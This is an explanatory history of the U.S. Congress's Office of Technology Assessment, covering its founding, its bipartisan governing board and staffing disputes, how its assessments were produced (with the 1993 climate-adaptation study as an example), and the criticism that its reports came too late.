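# The Office of Technology Assessment: publicly funded technology foresight and its abolition in 1995

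## What was the Office of Technology Assessment, and why did Congress create it?

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was a small agency of the United States Congress that studied the likely effects of new technologies on society, the economy and the environment. Congress created it by law in October 1972, and it operated from early 1974 until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), it produced about 750 publications, including background papers, technical memoranda, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. Keiper's history of the office, *Science and Congress* (2005), puts the number of book-length studies at only a few hundred. The subjects ranged from coal slurry and missile basing to contact lenses, municipal waste and hip fractures in people over fifty. OTA's staff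 wrote mainly for congressional committees, whose members had to vote on programmes and rules in technical fields that few of them had studied.

### What "technology assessment" meant

In the Technology Assessment Act of 1972, the U.S. Congress gave the office the basic function of providing "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of applications of technology. Under the act, the office was to identify impacts, trace cause and effect where it could, look for other technical methods and programmes that would reach the same goal, and compare the effects of each. It was also to point out where the evidence was too limited and more research was needed.

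A House subcommittee first used the term "technology assessment" in an October 1966 report on pesticides, radioactive waste, unemployment and computer data banks, among other things. Its members wanted an "early warning" system, and a 1970 bill still used that phrase. The milder "early indications" came later and suited what the sponsors were by then telling their colleagues. In *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, a guide to the new law for members and their staffs, Hahn and Chalk (1972) stressed that assessment covered more than harmful effects and was not meant to decide whether anyone should use a technology or to slow it down. They also used "technology" broadly enough to include social inventions. The National Science Foundation, a federal agency that supports research, was then funding assessments of offshore oil production, cloud seeding and no-fault insurance.

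Technology assessment differs from forecasting in the strict sense. A forecaster estimates how likely an event is, often as a percentage and by a certain date, such as a 30 per cent chance that airlines will be flying a given aircraft within ten years. An assessor assumes that airlines will fly it and asks who will hear the noise, what the exhaust will do to the upper atmosphere, and what Congress could do about either. In the Act, the word "probable" indicates which effects are worth reporting, but the Act does not require assessors to give a numerical probability.

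Emilio Daddario, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee and later became OTA's first director, wrote in 1967 that assessment "is not technological forecasting or program planning", though it used prediction to bring out the consequences of a programme. He thought assessors should concentrate on effects that they could predict "with a useful degree of probability", which in his view meant mostly short-term effects that natural scientists could measure. Shifts in people's values mattered too, but he thought them too slow and too hard to predict. By contrast, President Nixon's National Goals Research Staff, a White House planning group, described technology assessment in 1970 as "a systematic planning or forecasting process". Congress never formally defined the term, and Keiper writes that in practice it came to mean whatever OTA happened to be doing.

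### Advice from the people who ran the programmes

Members of Congress were asking for their own technical advisers some years before the term "technology assessment" came into use. In January 1963 George Miller, the California Democrat who chaired the House Committee on Science and Astronautics, complained that members had to take a great deal on faith when the executive branch sent them its decisions. The sums at stake were growing fast. NASA's budget had risen from $500 million to $1.9 billion in two years, according to *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*, a fact sheet from CSRL, an advocacy group that wants the office restored.

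Senator Edward Bartlett, Democrat of Alaska, described the problem more precisely that August, when he introduced a bill for a congressional office of science and technology. He argued that the president could call on the whole scientific community, while congressional committees too often relied on the testimony of "the very scientists who have conceived the program", who would also spend the money if Congress approved it. The rest of the case for OTA builds on this conflict of interest. Such witnesses could mislead a committee without lying, by choosing what to present, if no one on the committee knew the field well enough to question them. Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, conceded to Daddario's subcommittee that he thought the executive's work had outgrown Congress's ability to deal with it.

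Bartlett's bill died in committee. After a study in 1964, the subcommittee's staff suggested making better use of the National Academy of Sciences and adding technically trained people to existing staffs, but did not propose a new agency. Daddario's growing worry about pollution and other side effects of technical progress revived the idea. The historian Kunkle (1995) argues in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* that the concept of technology assessment came out of concern for the environment, but that Congress set up an office because it wanted technical advice independent of the executive branch.

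The record of the debates mostly supports him. By the hearings of May 1970, Daddario himself was presenting the proposal as a matter of constitutional balance. He argued that Congress needed its own technical information, "without having to depend almost solely on the Executive Branch", to remain an equal branch of government. He later gave the supersonic airliner as an example, in an interview for Business Week's *The Debate Over Assessing Technology* (1972). Environmentalists who opposed the aircraft had charged that its exhaust could damage the atmosphere's natural filter against radiation and so cause skin cancer. That charge lost credibility because it came from opponents, and the claim that foreign sales would help the balance of payments had little effect because it came from the aircraft's advocates in the administration. Congress had nobody of its own to check either claim.

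When the bill reached the House floor on 8 February 1972, Charles Mosher of Ohio, the subcommittee's senior Republican, told the House that its members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies", which were then under a president of his own party. The bill as drafted let the president appoint four members of the public to OTA's governing board, beside four members of Congress, the heads of two existing congressional agencies and OTA's director. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, counted seven of the eleven as open to the president's influence, and at the end of the debate the House voted to fill the board with members of Congress instead. The final version, after talks with the Senate, had twelve of them, split evenly by party. The House then passed the amended bill by 256 votes to 118, as Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 343* records. Democrats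 favoured it by 180 to 39, while Republicans divided 76 to 79. The Senate passed its version in September without debate, and Nixon signed the Act on 13 October.

Historians often place OTA within a wider effort by Congress to recover power from Nixon. Kunkle groups it with the War Powers Act of 1973, which limited the president's freedom to commit troops, and the creation of the Congressional Budget Office in 1974. Keiper goes back a little further, to the Johnson administration's misleading statements about Vietnam. The conflict with Nixon is clearly part of the explanation, but the push for OTA began before his presidency. Miller and Bartlett, both Democrats, made their complaints in 1963, under a Democratic president, and Daddario introduced his first bill in 1967. The conflict better explains why a proposal that had stalled in 1970 passed in 1972, and why Senator Edward Kennedy, the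 board's first chairman, could appeal to "recent events", meaning Watergate, when he asked the appropriators for money.

### Was it possible, and did it need a new agency?

Some critics thought technology assessment was hopeless. Larry Ruff, an economist at the University of California at San Diego, told the subcommittee in March 1970 that it was "conceptually impossible". He argued that human societies were too complex for any committee to trace the effects of one technology, even in hindsight. He would have left the job to the market and charged polluters a fee. The management writer Peter Drucker held that nobody could know the long-term effects of a new technology, and predicted a fiasco.

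Businessmen tended to fear the opposite, that the office would be too effective, and called it "technology arrestment". William Baker, the vice-president for research at Bell Labs, told Business Week that the only result assessors could be sure of was restraining technical progress. Others had in mind the Alaska pipeline, where an environmental impact study had delayed construction for two years, at a cost of $9 million that the pipeline company expected to pay. But *The Genie in the Bottle*, an anonymous commentary in Resources, argued that assessment could promote technologies as well as restrain them, since useful ones may languish when no single producer can keep the profits for long.

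The best answer to both groups came from engineers who had tried technology assessment. The National Academy of Engineering carried out three trial assessments at the request of Miller's committee and reported in 1969. Its panel at first suspected that the results would mostly hinder new technology, but ended up persuaded that a group of experts could gather useful data and give legislators a choice of strategies. I think this only partly answers Ruff, because a panel can write a sensible assessment and still be wrong about what will happen. Nixon's science adviser, Edward David, still thought the process "very primitive" in April 1972.

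The objection that lasted was about cost, and it depends on the work of the other support agencies, which supply Congress with analysis. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), a part of the Library of Congress called the Legislative Reference Service until 1970, answers questions from individual members and committees. The General Accounting Office (GAO), founded in 1921 and renamed the Government Accountability Office in 2004, audits federal spending and examines how programmes have worked. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), created in 1974, estimates what bills and budgets will cost. OTA made long studies of technologies and their consequences, normally for a committee.

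In 1972 CBO did not yet exist, and several Republicans asked why CRS or GAO could not take on the work. H. R. Gross of Iowa, a famously frugal member, called OTA "one more boondoggling board" and proposed that GAO hire the few people necessary. Lester Jayson, the director of the Legislative Reference Service, had also argued against a new agency in 1970, testifying that his staff already routinely studied technologies and their effects and that "two agencies require more support than one". But he weakened his own bid by passing on a warning that any important assessment would cause controversy, and that his service had no experience of defending its findings in public against interests that wanted to change or suppress them.

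Mosher replied that the existing agencies had a different purpose. GAO looked at programmes after the event, and the Library had neither the right kind of competence nor the interest. Congress adopted this view in the Act, formally finding that its existing agencies "are not designed" to supply such information. It also told GAO to handle OTA's accounting, personnel and procurement, which partly answered the complaint about overheads. Still, Mosher had shown only that nobody was doing the job. Congress could have given GAO or CRS a new division with a new purpose, and every later critic of the office could argue that it should have.

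### The law, the money and the staff

In the Act, Congress authorised up to $5 million for OTA's first two fiscal years and "such sums as may be necessary" afterwards. This authorisation only permitted Congress to appropriate money. The money itself comes from an appropriation, which Congress votes on separately each year, and an agency without one cannot pay its staff. OTA could also use its powers only "within the limits of available appropriations".

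Nixon signed the Act in October 1972, but OTA received no funds until 1 November 1973, according to its annual report to Congress (Office of Technology Assessment, 1975). For more than a year, OTA existed only in law. The same has been true since its closure, because Congress withdrew its funding but never repealed the Act. The founding section was still in the U.S. Code in January 2026, under the heading *Office of Technology Assessment*.

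OTA was never large. According to the Congressional Research Service, its annual appropriation grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974, its first, to a high of $21.3 million in fiscal 1995. Much of that growth was inflation. In 2019 dollars, the budget rose from $8.6 million in fiscal 1974 to a peak of $35.1 million in fiscal 1992, then fell to $33.4 million in fiscal 1995, so the office was losing purchasing power before Congress voted to close it.

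Staff numbers changed less. OTA reported 42 people in fiscal 1974 and 151 in fiscal 1977. Congress then began to set a staff ceiling in the appropriation itself, at 130 employees for fiscal 1978, 139 for 1984 and 143 from 1985 until OTA closed. Reported totals reached 210 in the early 1990s, probably because OTA had started to count contractors. OTA relied heavily on contractors, especially for knowledge of new fields that a permanent staff of 143 could not cover.

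## How did a bipartisan board govern the office?

OTA answered to the Technology Assessment Board, which had twelve voting members from Congress. Six were senators and six were representatives, with three from each party in each chamber. Under the Act, OTA's director was a thirteenth member without a vote. House and Senate negotiators agreed on the even split. Kunkle records that Jack Brooks's amendment would have had each chamber send three members of the majority party and two of the minority. Democrats controlled both chambers, so they would have held six of the ten seats.

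### Seven votes out of twelve

The board made policy and the director carried it out. The board appointed the director for a six-year term but could dismiss him sooner, and the Act did not require it to show cause. It needed a majority vote to subpoena witnesses and documents or to report a recommendation. Each party held six seats and a majority took seven votes, so neither party could do either alone. A party-line vote to dismiss a director would have tied if all members voted.

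Keiper writes that the board apparently never used its subpoena power. It may have had little need to, because the Act required every executive department and agency to give OTA information, estimates and technical help on request, and allowed them to lend it staff. This partly addressed the old complaint that committees knew only what officials chose to tell them.

The chair alternated between the House and the Senate with each new Congress, and the vice chair always came from the other chamber. The two customarily belonged to different parties, though the Act did not require it. In 1974, Edward Kennedy was chairman and Charles Mosher, the Ohio Republican who had argued for the bill in the House, was vice chairman (Office of Technology Assessment, 1974). A year later, Olin Teague, a Texas Democrat, was chairman and Senator Clifford Case, a New Jersey Republican, was vice chairman. The Act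 gave the vice chair little power beyond standing in when the chairman was away.

Two provisions of the Act depended heavily on good faith. Under the first, the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate appointed the members, but the Act provided no remedy if either failed to do so, as happened in the House in 1995. Under the second, the director hired staff "in accordance with such policies as the Board shall prescribe", which gave board members a say in who worked at OTA. Several of them used it in the early years.

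### Who could ask for a study

Most requests came from committee chairmen. The chairman of any House, Senate or joint committee could ask for a study, either for himself or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The board could also start a study, as could the director after consulting the board, but other members of Congress could not.

Formally, the minority had to go through a chairman from the other party, but according to Keiper, OTA would not accept a chairman's request unless the committee's senior minority member agreed to it. The office also usually consulted the leaders of other committees with a claim to the subject. The request then went to the board, which approved each project and allotted the money. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress for 1977* (1978) lists some of the board's tests, such as whether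 the subject was or would probably become a major national issue, and whether OTA could add something that others could not. OTA's staff sometimes suggested ideas for studies in conversation with committee aides.

A member who did not chair a committee had to persuade a chairman to request a study or take the question to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which worked for individual members. Mosher had defended this rule in 1972, arguing that OTA's studies would be much larger than those of the Library of Congress and would deal with major decisions before a committee. He had a point, since an office of about 130 people could hardly have taken requests from all 535 members. But a member could spend years in Congress without dealing with OTA. CRS reports complaints that the office served only a narrow constituency, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part*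 (2026), a commentary on the latest attempt to revive OTA, argues that too few members used it.

The rule also favored the majority party in the choice of subjects. Committee chairmen come from that party, and until 1981 all of them were Democrats. Republicans on the committees could not request a study, although those on the board could vote against one.

### An advisory council with little to do

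Brooks's amendment had taken outsiders off the board, so the negotiators gave them seats on a Technology Assessment Advisory Council. The board appointed ten eminent members of the public to the council, each for at most two four-year terms. The head of GAO and the director of CRS also served on it. Its first chairman was Harold Brown, the president of the California Institute of Technology. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Technology Assessment Advisory Council*, its last members included the biologist Joshua Lederberg and a retired president of Dow Chemical.

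The advisory council's role was vague from the start. The Act let it review OTA's activities and findings only "upon request by the Board". It had no vote and no money to allot, and it could not take up any task unasked. At the first joint meeting, council members began suggesting subjects, including environmental policy. Mosher cut them short and warned that Congress "would immediately rebel" at any sign that OTA was making policy.

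The board then chose OTA's first study without consulting the council. Kennedy wanted help for his health subcommittee, which had heard contradictory testimony about generic drugs from manufacturers and from administration experts. The plan had been to consult the council before approving studies, but the council was not due to meet for another month. "It's ridiculous," said Senator Ernest Hollings of South Carolina, and Daddario agreed to go ahead.

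Brown gave up the chair around the end of 1975. In his letter he called OTA's reputation "mixed" and complained that the office spent its time on immediate problems instead of studying the effects of new technology "before those effects are upon us". Kunkle says he left because the board had sidelined the council. The letter, as Keiper quotes it, is more about OTA's choice of subjects, and Brown seems to have stayed on as an ordinary member until January 1977, when he became President Carter's Secretary of Defense. The two grievances are hard to separate, however, because the council was the only body involved that had no committee business of its own to speed up.

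The board responded in July 1977 by approving a reserve of about a quarter of the money for assessments, for long-term studies that Congress was not yet requesting. That year it also gave the council two long-range programmes to oversee, and it had the council screen candidates for director. The council's members, who all had full-time jobs elsewhere, acknowledged that there were limits to what they could manage. They wrote in the annual report that the council would have to improve its work "if it is to justify its existence".

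### The quarrel over Kennedy

Conservatives distrusted Kennedy's part in OTA before the office opened. In 1973 National Review worried that he would make it a "political weapon", and a Wall Street Journal article suggested that he meant to use it to prepare a run for president in 1976. Later events gave them some reason to worry. Kennedy was probably the board's most active member, and he had his own aides working inside OTA. Norman (1977) reported in *O.T.A. Caught in Partisan Crossfire* that most of the other senators on the board did too, and some OTA officials complained that such appointments did not belong in a nonpartisan office. The political scientist Bruce Bimber later wrote that these hiring practices created a "potential for politicization of studies" that was obvious to people inside and outside the office (quoted in Keiper).

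On 18 May 1977 Daddario announced that he was resigning. A few days later William Safire, a New York Times columnist who had written speeches for Nixon, wrote that Kennedy had forced Daddario out to replace him with an aide, Ellis Mottur. He called OTA "the happy hunting ground for Kennedy apparatchiks". Norman traced the story to Marjorie Holt, a conservative Republican from Maryland and the board's vice chair. Within a week of Daddario's announcement Holt resigned too, complaining of a "one-man operation".

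Holt had just lost three arguments with Kennedy. Kennedy had objected to a second term on the council for Fred Bucy, a Texas Instruments executive, citing his poor attendance, but Holt suspected the real reason was Bucy's opinions. Kennedy also wanted the council to review OTA's operations, and Holt expected a biased review because she thought the council was too close to him. Finally, he proposed a quick study of the data behind a planned ban on the sweetener saccharin. Holt said the study would add nothing and was meant only to support his position.

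Two of these defeats did not last. In July, after her resignation had taken effect, the board gave Bucy another four years. The council spent about three months planning its review, then recommended postponing it because the search for a new director had to come first. Only the saccharin study went ahead as Kennedy wished.

Safire's main charge is also poorly supported. Daddario denied that anyone had pushed him out, and wrote in his resignation letter that he had always planned to leave once OTA was established. Mottur did not get the job. Kennedy sent more than 5,000 letters asking for nominations, the council screened 219 names, and in October the board chose Russell Peterson, a former Republican governor of Delaware. Critics also pointed to Kennedy's ties with Jerome Wiesner, who had succeeded Brown as the council's chairman, but the council itself had elected Wiesner while Teague chaired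 the board.

The complaint that Kennedy dominated the board was better founded. Norman, who doubted much of the other criticism, wrote that Kennedy's views usually prevailed. In the few votes on major questions, the dissenters were Holt, the two other House Republicans and Teague, a Democrat, but no Republican senators. The board was divided by chamber at least as much as by party, and giving the parties equal numbers did not prevent this. The division may be connected with the aides, since it was mostly senators who had placed people in the office, but no record of the votes proves the connection.

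Senator Richard Schweiker, a Pennsylvania Republican, left the board in June, saying only that he no longer had time for it. In late July a House and Senate conference committee cut OTA's budget request by about $1.6 million, to just over $7 million, and ordered it to reduce its staff to 130. OTA had to dismiss people, and those who remained worked at nine addresses on Capitol Hill. The board had no say in the cuts because appropriators set the budget, and Norman concluded that OTA had not yet proved its worth to them.

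OTA also had critics on the left, who called it a rubber stamp for the White House that was afraid of controversial subjects, according to *Reassessing the Office of Technology*, a study from the conservative Heritage Foundation. But the association with Kennedy proved more lasting. In *Fat City* (1980), a catalogue of government waste, Donald Lambro charged that OTA often worked on causes dear to Kennedy and other liberals. Lambro was then covering Washington for the news agency UPI, according to a 1981 review in the libertarian magazine Reason. He called the studies "duplicative, frequently shoddy, not altogether objective, and often ignored", as quoted by the history website Bunk. Bunk counters with a 1977 GAO review that credited OTA with "significant contributions", which addresses the studies' usefulness but not Lambro's charge of bias. A better reply is that Democratic chairmen sent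 in the requests, so the subjects were likely to be ones Democrats cared about, though this doesn't settle whether the findings leaned the same way.

### Peterson takes over hiring

Peterson took over in January 1978. He was a chemist who had spent 26 years at DuPont and had chaired the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body. He told Keiper that before he accepted, the heads of the National Academy of Sciences and two related bodies had warned him, "Don't take that job unless you have the ability to hire and fire." He stopped board members from placing their aides at OTA. Two powerful senators, one from each party, objected, and one threatened to halve the budget. Peterson recalled answering that he would rather have "half the budget and a credible organization".

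Peterson gave this account more than twenty years later, and it presents him favorably. But it describes a Republican senator defending patronage, which a Republican would have had no reason to do if it had been a Democratic scheme. Equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans on the board had prevented either party from taking over the office, but had not discouraged members of both from sharing out its jobs.

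Peterson fell out with the board over a list of priorities for OTA. He wanted the office to look further ahead, so he and his staff asked more than 5,000 outsiders for advice and drew up a list that ran from water and food supply to educational technology. The council was delighted, but Orrin Hatch, the Utah Republican who had taken Schweiker's seat, was angry that the list included a study of population growth and mentioned contraception. As Peterson remembered it, Hatch later accused him of ethical lapses and extravagance. Peterson resigned early in 1979, after little more than a year, and became president of the Audubon Society, a conservation group.

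Keiper credits Peterson with saving OTA, while Kunkle thinks he nearly got it abolished by seeking too much independence. Peterson's deputy described him as "an avowed environmentalist" who would not put up with opposition. Keiper's and Kunkle's judgements are easier to reconcile because they concern different powers. Peterson took control of hiring away from the board, and his successors kept it. He also tried but failed to take over much of the choice of subjects.

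### Gibbons and the distance from the board

John Gibbons, a physicist from Tennessee, succeeded him in 1979. Gibbons had already chaired an OTA advisory panel on saving energy in homes, and many insiders thought he was the office's last chance. That March, Senator Jim Sasser, the Democrat who chaired the Senate subcommittee on OTA's appropriation, said he was "troubled" by the office and that his colleagues' constant questions made him doubt it was needed.

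Gibbons stopped trying to set an agenda from outside. He surveyed the committees every year to learn what they would need, brought cost overruns under control, and worked to keep OTA out of party fights, an approach Bimber later called a strategy of neutrality. The board still appointed the director and approved every project, but it no longer took part in hiring staff. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it also stopped choosing the advisory panels, the groups of outside experts and interested parties that OTA assembled for each study to criticise its drafts.

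That removed the source of the trouble in 1977. A senator who disliked a report could still attack it, but he could no longer point to a rival's aide on the team. In its closing report, the Office of Technology Assessment praised the board's "exceptionally constructive and cordial spirit of bipartisanship". Such praise is expected in a farewell. Stronger evidence is that Hatch, who had helped to drive Peterson out, was still on the board at its last meeting in October 1995, as was Kennedy.

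The board's even party split mattered more in these later years than it had in the 1970s. When Republicans took control of the Senate in January 1981, the board still had six members from each party, so the new majority gained no extra votes toward replacing the director, Gibbons. He stayed until 1993, for a total of fourteen years. That was more than two full terms, so members of both parties must have been content to keep him.

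Peterson's reform probably weakened support for OTA in Congress. A senator with an aide inside the office had a personal reason to protect its budget, and the reform removed that reason. *The Political Economy of Expertise*, a 2019 Cato Unbound essay sceptical of reviving the office, argues that the course Gibbons set left OTA with few enemies but no constituency that would fight for it.

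## How was a study made, and was the work too slow?

OTA's main product was the full assessment, a book-length study that usually took eighteen months to two years. Peter Blair, then an OTA assistant director, put the typical direct cost at about $500,000 in *Technology Assessment* (1994) and added that indirect costs were often substantial. The most candid account of how these studies went is *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), which five staff members wrote for OTA's managers. They read eighteen full assessments, interviewed the people who had directed them, and asked seventeen current and former congressional aides for their opinions. OTA's programme managers had picked the eighteen as examples of good policy analysis, so the sample was probably better than OTA's typical work.

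### From request to release

OTA's staff discussed a subject with a committee's members and aides before a formal request was written, according to a chart in OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. OTA often received far more requests than it could take on, so its staff also checked whether they had the people for each study. Settling the scope then took a great deal of effort, Blair said. Changes in scope could delay contractors' work or raise its cost. The Congressional Research Service recounts that a Senate subcommittee asked in 1979 about contracts that had overrun their budgets or deadlines. OTA replied that it hired contractors early, partly to help define a study, and then had to change their contracts as the definition changed.

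The director next took a proposal to the board, which met about every six weeks while Congress was sitting, so a decision could take that long. But approval also gave OTA some political protection, because members of both parties had agreed, before anyone knew the findings, that the subject deserved a study.

OTA then assembled a project team. The eighteen teams OTA's working group examined had an average of four members, including the project director, and about three-quarters of the teams included both natural and social scientists. According to OTA's *The Assessment Process*, about 40 per cent of the research staff were temporary and had been recruited for particular studies. This let a small office cover subjects from osteoporosis to nuclear disarmament, but it also meant that many staff were new to Congress, OTA or both.

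The study's advisory panel met two or three times. Its members criticised drafts and suggested other approaches, but OTA did not ask them to agree with each other. Blair explained that Congress probably would not have asked for the study if a consensus had been possible. The team had to have something ready for outsiders to read at each meeting, and OTA heard objections early that would otherwise have come up on the day of publication.

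In the early years, contractors did much of the writing and a small staff coordinated them. Blair, who later wrote a book about OTA, said in the Statecraft interview *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that the results were too technical for congressional aides and left out the context of the decision Congress had to make. OTA's staff therefore took over the writing. Contractors still analysed data and carried out case studies, but rewriting expert work for lay readers added a stage to every project.

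The research methods were fairly ordinary. About half of the eighteen teams held workshops, half reviewed the literature and about 40 per cent did case studies. Only about a fifth used quantitative analysis to describe the problem. To avoid taking sides, OTA gave Congress a list of policy options instead of a recommendation. Teams usually developed these options through "brainstorming" among the staff and the project director "sitting and thinking". OTA's working group found that about eight of the eighteen reports contained little or no analysis of their options, such as what each would cost, how well it would work or what else it might cause. Nearly all the project directors admitted that they had spent more time on the background, and two years of work often produced a thorough description of the problem but little detail on what Congress could do about it.

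For many aides, this was a poor use of the time. The group interviewed thirteen aides who were then working in Congress. Four found the options more useful, four found the background more useful, and five wanted both, though three of those five leaned towards the options. Almost all the aides agreed that if OTA presented options it had to analyse them, and some said that otherwise it should leave them out.

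OTA then sent the draft to outside reviewers. Blair said there were often as many as a hundred, and a full report went through several rounds. The working group thought that OTA might have to start paying reviewers and use smaller panels if it wanted faster studies, which suggests that many reviewers were unpaid. If so, the timetable depended partly on when they had spare time. OTA accepted this because a reviewer from an oil company or an environmental group could find mistakes that its own staff would miss.

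The board also had to authorise the release of the finished report. By voting to release it, members certified that OTA had considered the relevant interests and gone through proper review, but they did not endorse the findings. Blair told of a member who voted to release a controversial study of the textile industry and the next day issued a press release attacking some of its options. Blair saw nothing inconsistent in this, because the member had voted on the process and then spoken for his constituents.

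OTA sent each report to the committees that had asked for it, sent a summary to every member of Congress, and released the report to the public. The eighteen reports averaged 254 pages. Few members read that much, so the staff also wrote one-page versions called "Senator-sized summaries". Blair remembered requests for double spacing and larger type.

There is no reliable breakdown of how long each of these steps took. Even for the whole process, the working group gave an average of 24 months in one chapter and 26 in another, with a range from six months to more than 36. It blamed imprecise records. Some projects started well after the request, and OTA sometimes answered a single letter with a series of reports over many years.

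### A worked example: preparing for a warmer climate

In 1988, five full committees made Congress's first request to OTA for a major study of climate change. OTA planned to deliver a report on slowing climate change in the summer of 1990, according to the LTER Network, a group of ecological research sites. OTA's list of publications shows that the report, *Changing by Degrees*, came out in February 1991. It was at least five months late and had taken more than two years.

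Three committees, two in the Senate and one in the House, asked how the country could prepare for a climate that nobody could predict. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1992), published in March of that year, listed the study as already under way. OTA published a 63-page summary, *Preparing for an Uncertain Climate: Summary* (1993), in September 1993 and the first full volume in October. The work therefore took at least nineteen months.

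The Office of Technology Assessment's full report *Preparing for an Uncertain Climate* (1993) was a large project by OTA's standards. Rosina Bierbaum directed a team of seven instead of the usual four, and about two dozen contractors contributed. The 21-member advisory panel included a lawyer from the Environmental Defense Fund, a forestry director from the timber company Georgia-Pacific, the head of commodities at Quaker Oats, California's director of water resources, a climate modeller and a philosopher. OTA also held eight workshops, on wetlands, forests, western lands, farming, water, climate treaties, remote sensing and the government's own climate research. Panel members chaired several of the workshops, which gave the panel a more direct part in the research than two or three meetings could.

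The team's main difficulty was that climate models could estimate a rise in average global temperature but could not predict the regional changes in rainfall or temperature that mattered most to someone managing a reservoir or a forest. Three other groups had recently studied the effects of climate change, and some had relied on climate predictions. OTA proceeded by "deliberately avoiding predictions linked to any particular climate change scenario".

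The team began with the things people wanted to protect. It asked how sensitive each was to heat, drought and flooding, how long people would need to change the way they managed it, and which decisions of the early 1990s would still have effects decades later. It gave priority to cases where the damage might be very expensive or impossible to reverse, where preparing for disasters already made sense, and where the federal government had a significant role. On this basis it chose coasts, water, agriculture, wetlands, nature reserves and forests.

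Forestry is the clearest example of why it can make sense to act before the evidence is complete. Foresters who plant trees that live for many decades are relying on an assumption about the future climate, whether or not anyone can forecast it, and the trees may die before they mature if conditions change. Farmers have less reason to act early because they can switch crops much sooner. Engineers had a similar problem with reservoirs, which they designed on the assumption that past rainfall was a good guide to the future.

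OTA offered more than a hundred options and singled out some as "first steps". These included measures that would take a long time to complete and measures worth having even if the climate did not change, such as better planning for floods and droughts. Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and the Mississippi floods of 1993 struck during the study, and OTA used the cost of both to argue that the country was already coping badly with extreme weather. A faster study would have missed these examples, but it would have reached Congress before President Clinton announced on Earth Day 1993 that the United States would join the effort to hold its emissions to 1990 levels.

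### How OTA looked ahead

OTA used other methods where it had better data. *Changing by Degrees* estimated how different policies would affect American carbon dioxide emissions. A package of low-cost measures would significantly slow their growth over the following 25 years but could not easily bring them below their level at the time. An aggressive and possibly expensive programme might cut them to 35 per cent below that level by 2015. OTA expected them to rise again after that unless alternatives to fossil fuels had made substantial progress.

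These projections are conditional, since each figure depends on a choice by Congress. They are useful for comparing policies but hard to check later. Nobody can check the 35 per cent figure against 2015 emissions unless the government carried out the programme. OTA's work on adaptation is even harder to check, because OTA declined to predict a particular climate. A fair test would be whether the coasts, forests and water systems it called vulnerable proved to be so, and whether the first steps it proposed were worth the money.

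For some questions OTA relied mostly on technical judgement. In the 1980s, when the electric power industry was in turmoil and nuclear plants were running far over budget, OTA studied whether the power system would "fall apart" if the government allowed more competition. Most utilities had been telling John Dingell, who chaired the responsible House committee, that the industry would collapse. OTA found that competition was technically possible if Congress introduced it carefully. Blair, who ran the energy programme, told Statecraft that the study was partly foresight and that later events had proved it right.

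OTA and its supporters made larger claims about the Soviet Union. In the 1992 annual report, Gibbons wrote that OTA had projected in 1981 that an approaching fall in Soviet oil and gas output would weaken Moscow's economic hold on Eastern Europe and reduce its access to hard currency. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who served on OTA's board, went further in *In Memoriam* (Houghton 1995), telling the House that studies made between 1985 and 1990 had shown that the end of centrally planned economies was "inevitable".

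Both men were writing after the event and wanted to praise OTA, and neither cited an outside check. Gibbons's version is stronger because he describes a specific cause and specific effects. Houghton gave no date by which OTA had expected the planned economies to fail, so the prediction could hardly have turned out wrong.

By the 1990s OTA was doing less early warning than its founding Act suggested. OTA's working group classed thirteen of the eighteen assessments as "problem-driven", meaning that a committee had asked how to fix something. Only five began with a technology and explored its possible effects. The problem-driven reports also got better marks for their analysis. The group was cautious because the sample was small, but suggested that analysts may find current problems easier to understand than future ones.

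In 1994 Blair acknowledged the change, saying that congressional committees almost totally determined what OTA did. He called it a mixture of pragmatism and congressional priorities. The long-range agenda Russell Peterson had wanted in 1978 would have competed with the committees' requests for people and money, and many of the committees' chairmen sat on the board.

The change also made it easier to accuse OTA of being slow. When a committee asks about a problem it is already dealing with, a bill may advance before the study is finished. If OTA had been studying a technology that nobody was yet trying to regulate, a two-year wait would have mattered much less.

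### Late for the vote

Jon Peha, a Carnegie Mellon University professor quoted by the Congressional Research Service, thought that slowness was probably the most frequent criticism of OTA, from supporters as well as opponents. In the early years critics thought that OTA produced too many short analyses, but later they thought that it concentrated on long-range studies and neglected what committees needed. OTA's work had changed too. In the 1970s board members could get quick studies of drugs and saccharin for their own committees, while a decade later the typical product was a long book that had been through several rounds of review.

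Robert Walker, a Pennsylvania Republican and former chairman of the House Committee on Science, made the case against OTA in 2001, writing that its reports too often "came well after the decisions had been made". He allowed that a late report might have intellectual value, but said it did not help Congress, which was paying for it, do its job.

An OTA study took two years on average, as long as a Congress lasts. A chairman who asked for an assessment in his first month was unlikely to see it before the next election, and any bill that had not passed by the end of that Congress had to start again. Some aides told OTA's working group that reports were often not ready for important mark-ups, the sessions in which a committee amends a bill line by line. Several were frustrated that OTA would not do a more modest study, with options, when they needed one sooner.

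Reports could also be slow to use once they arrived. Most of the aides had time to read only the summary, and about half of the eighteen reports had no index to help them find anything else. The group could barely locate the findings and options in some reports, and needed days to absorb the worst ones. An aide with only days before a mark-up would probably have used another source.

Committees chose when to request a study, and some reports were late because the committee had asked too late for a full study to be useful. But the working group also found that OTA had sometimes underestimated the work or lacked the staff to do it.

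Two of the eighteen reports show that OTA could work faster. *Exploring the Moon and Mars* took six months and about six person-months. *Improving Automobile Fuel Economy* took fifteen months, but only one person worked on it, and that person thought a second could have cut the time to under a year. Neither report seems to have been worse as a result. George Brown, the California Democrat who chaired OTA's board, wrote in the agency's annual report that the committees responsible for space exploration were using the first as a textbook. According to the same annual report, the drafters of a bill to raise fuel economy standards made extensive use of the second.

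Both reports had directors who had run several assessments before and knew something of the subject. But many of the twelve new project directors the group interviewed had felt "somewhat adrift" at the start and wanted a mentor. This suggests that much of the usual two years went to learning a field and how OTA worked, as well as to panels and reviews. Two reports are thin evidence, though, and both had narrow subjects. The Moon and Mars study mainly set out the choices, and the other examined a single policy. A study of how climate change might affect six natural systems would have taken longer under any director.

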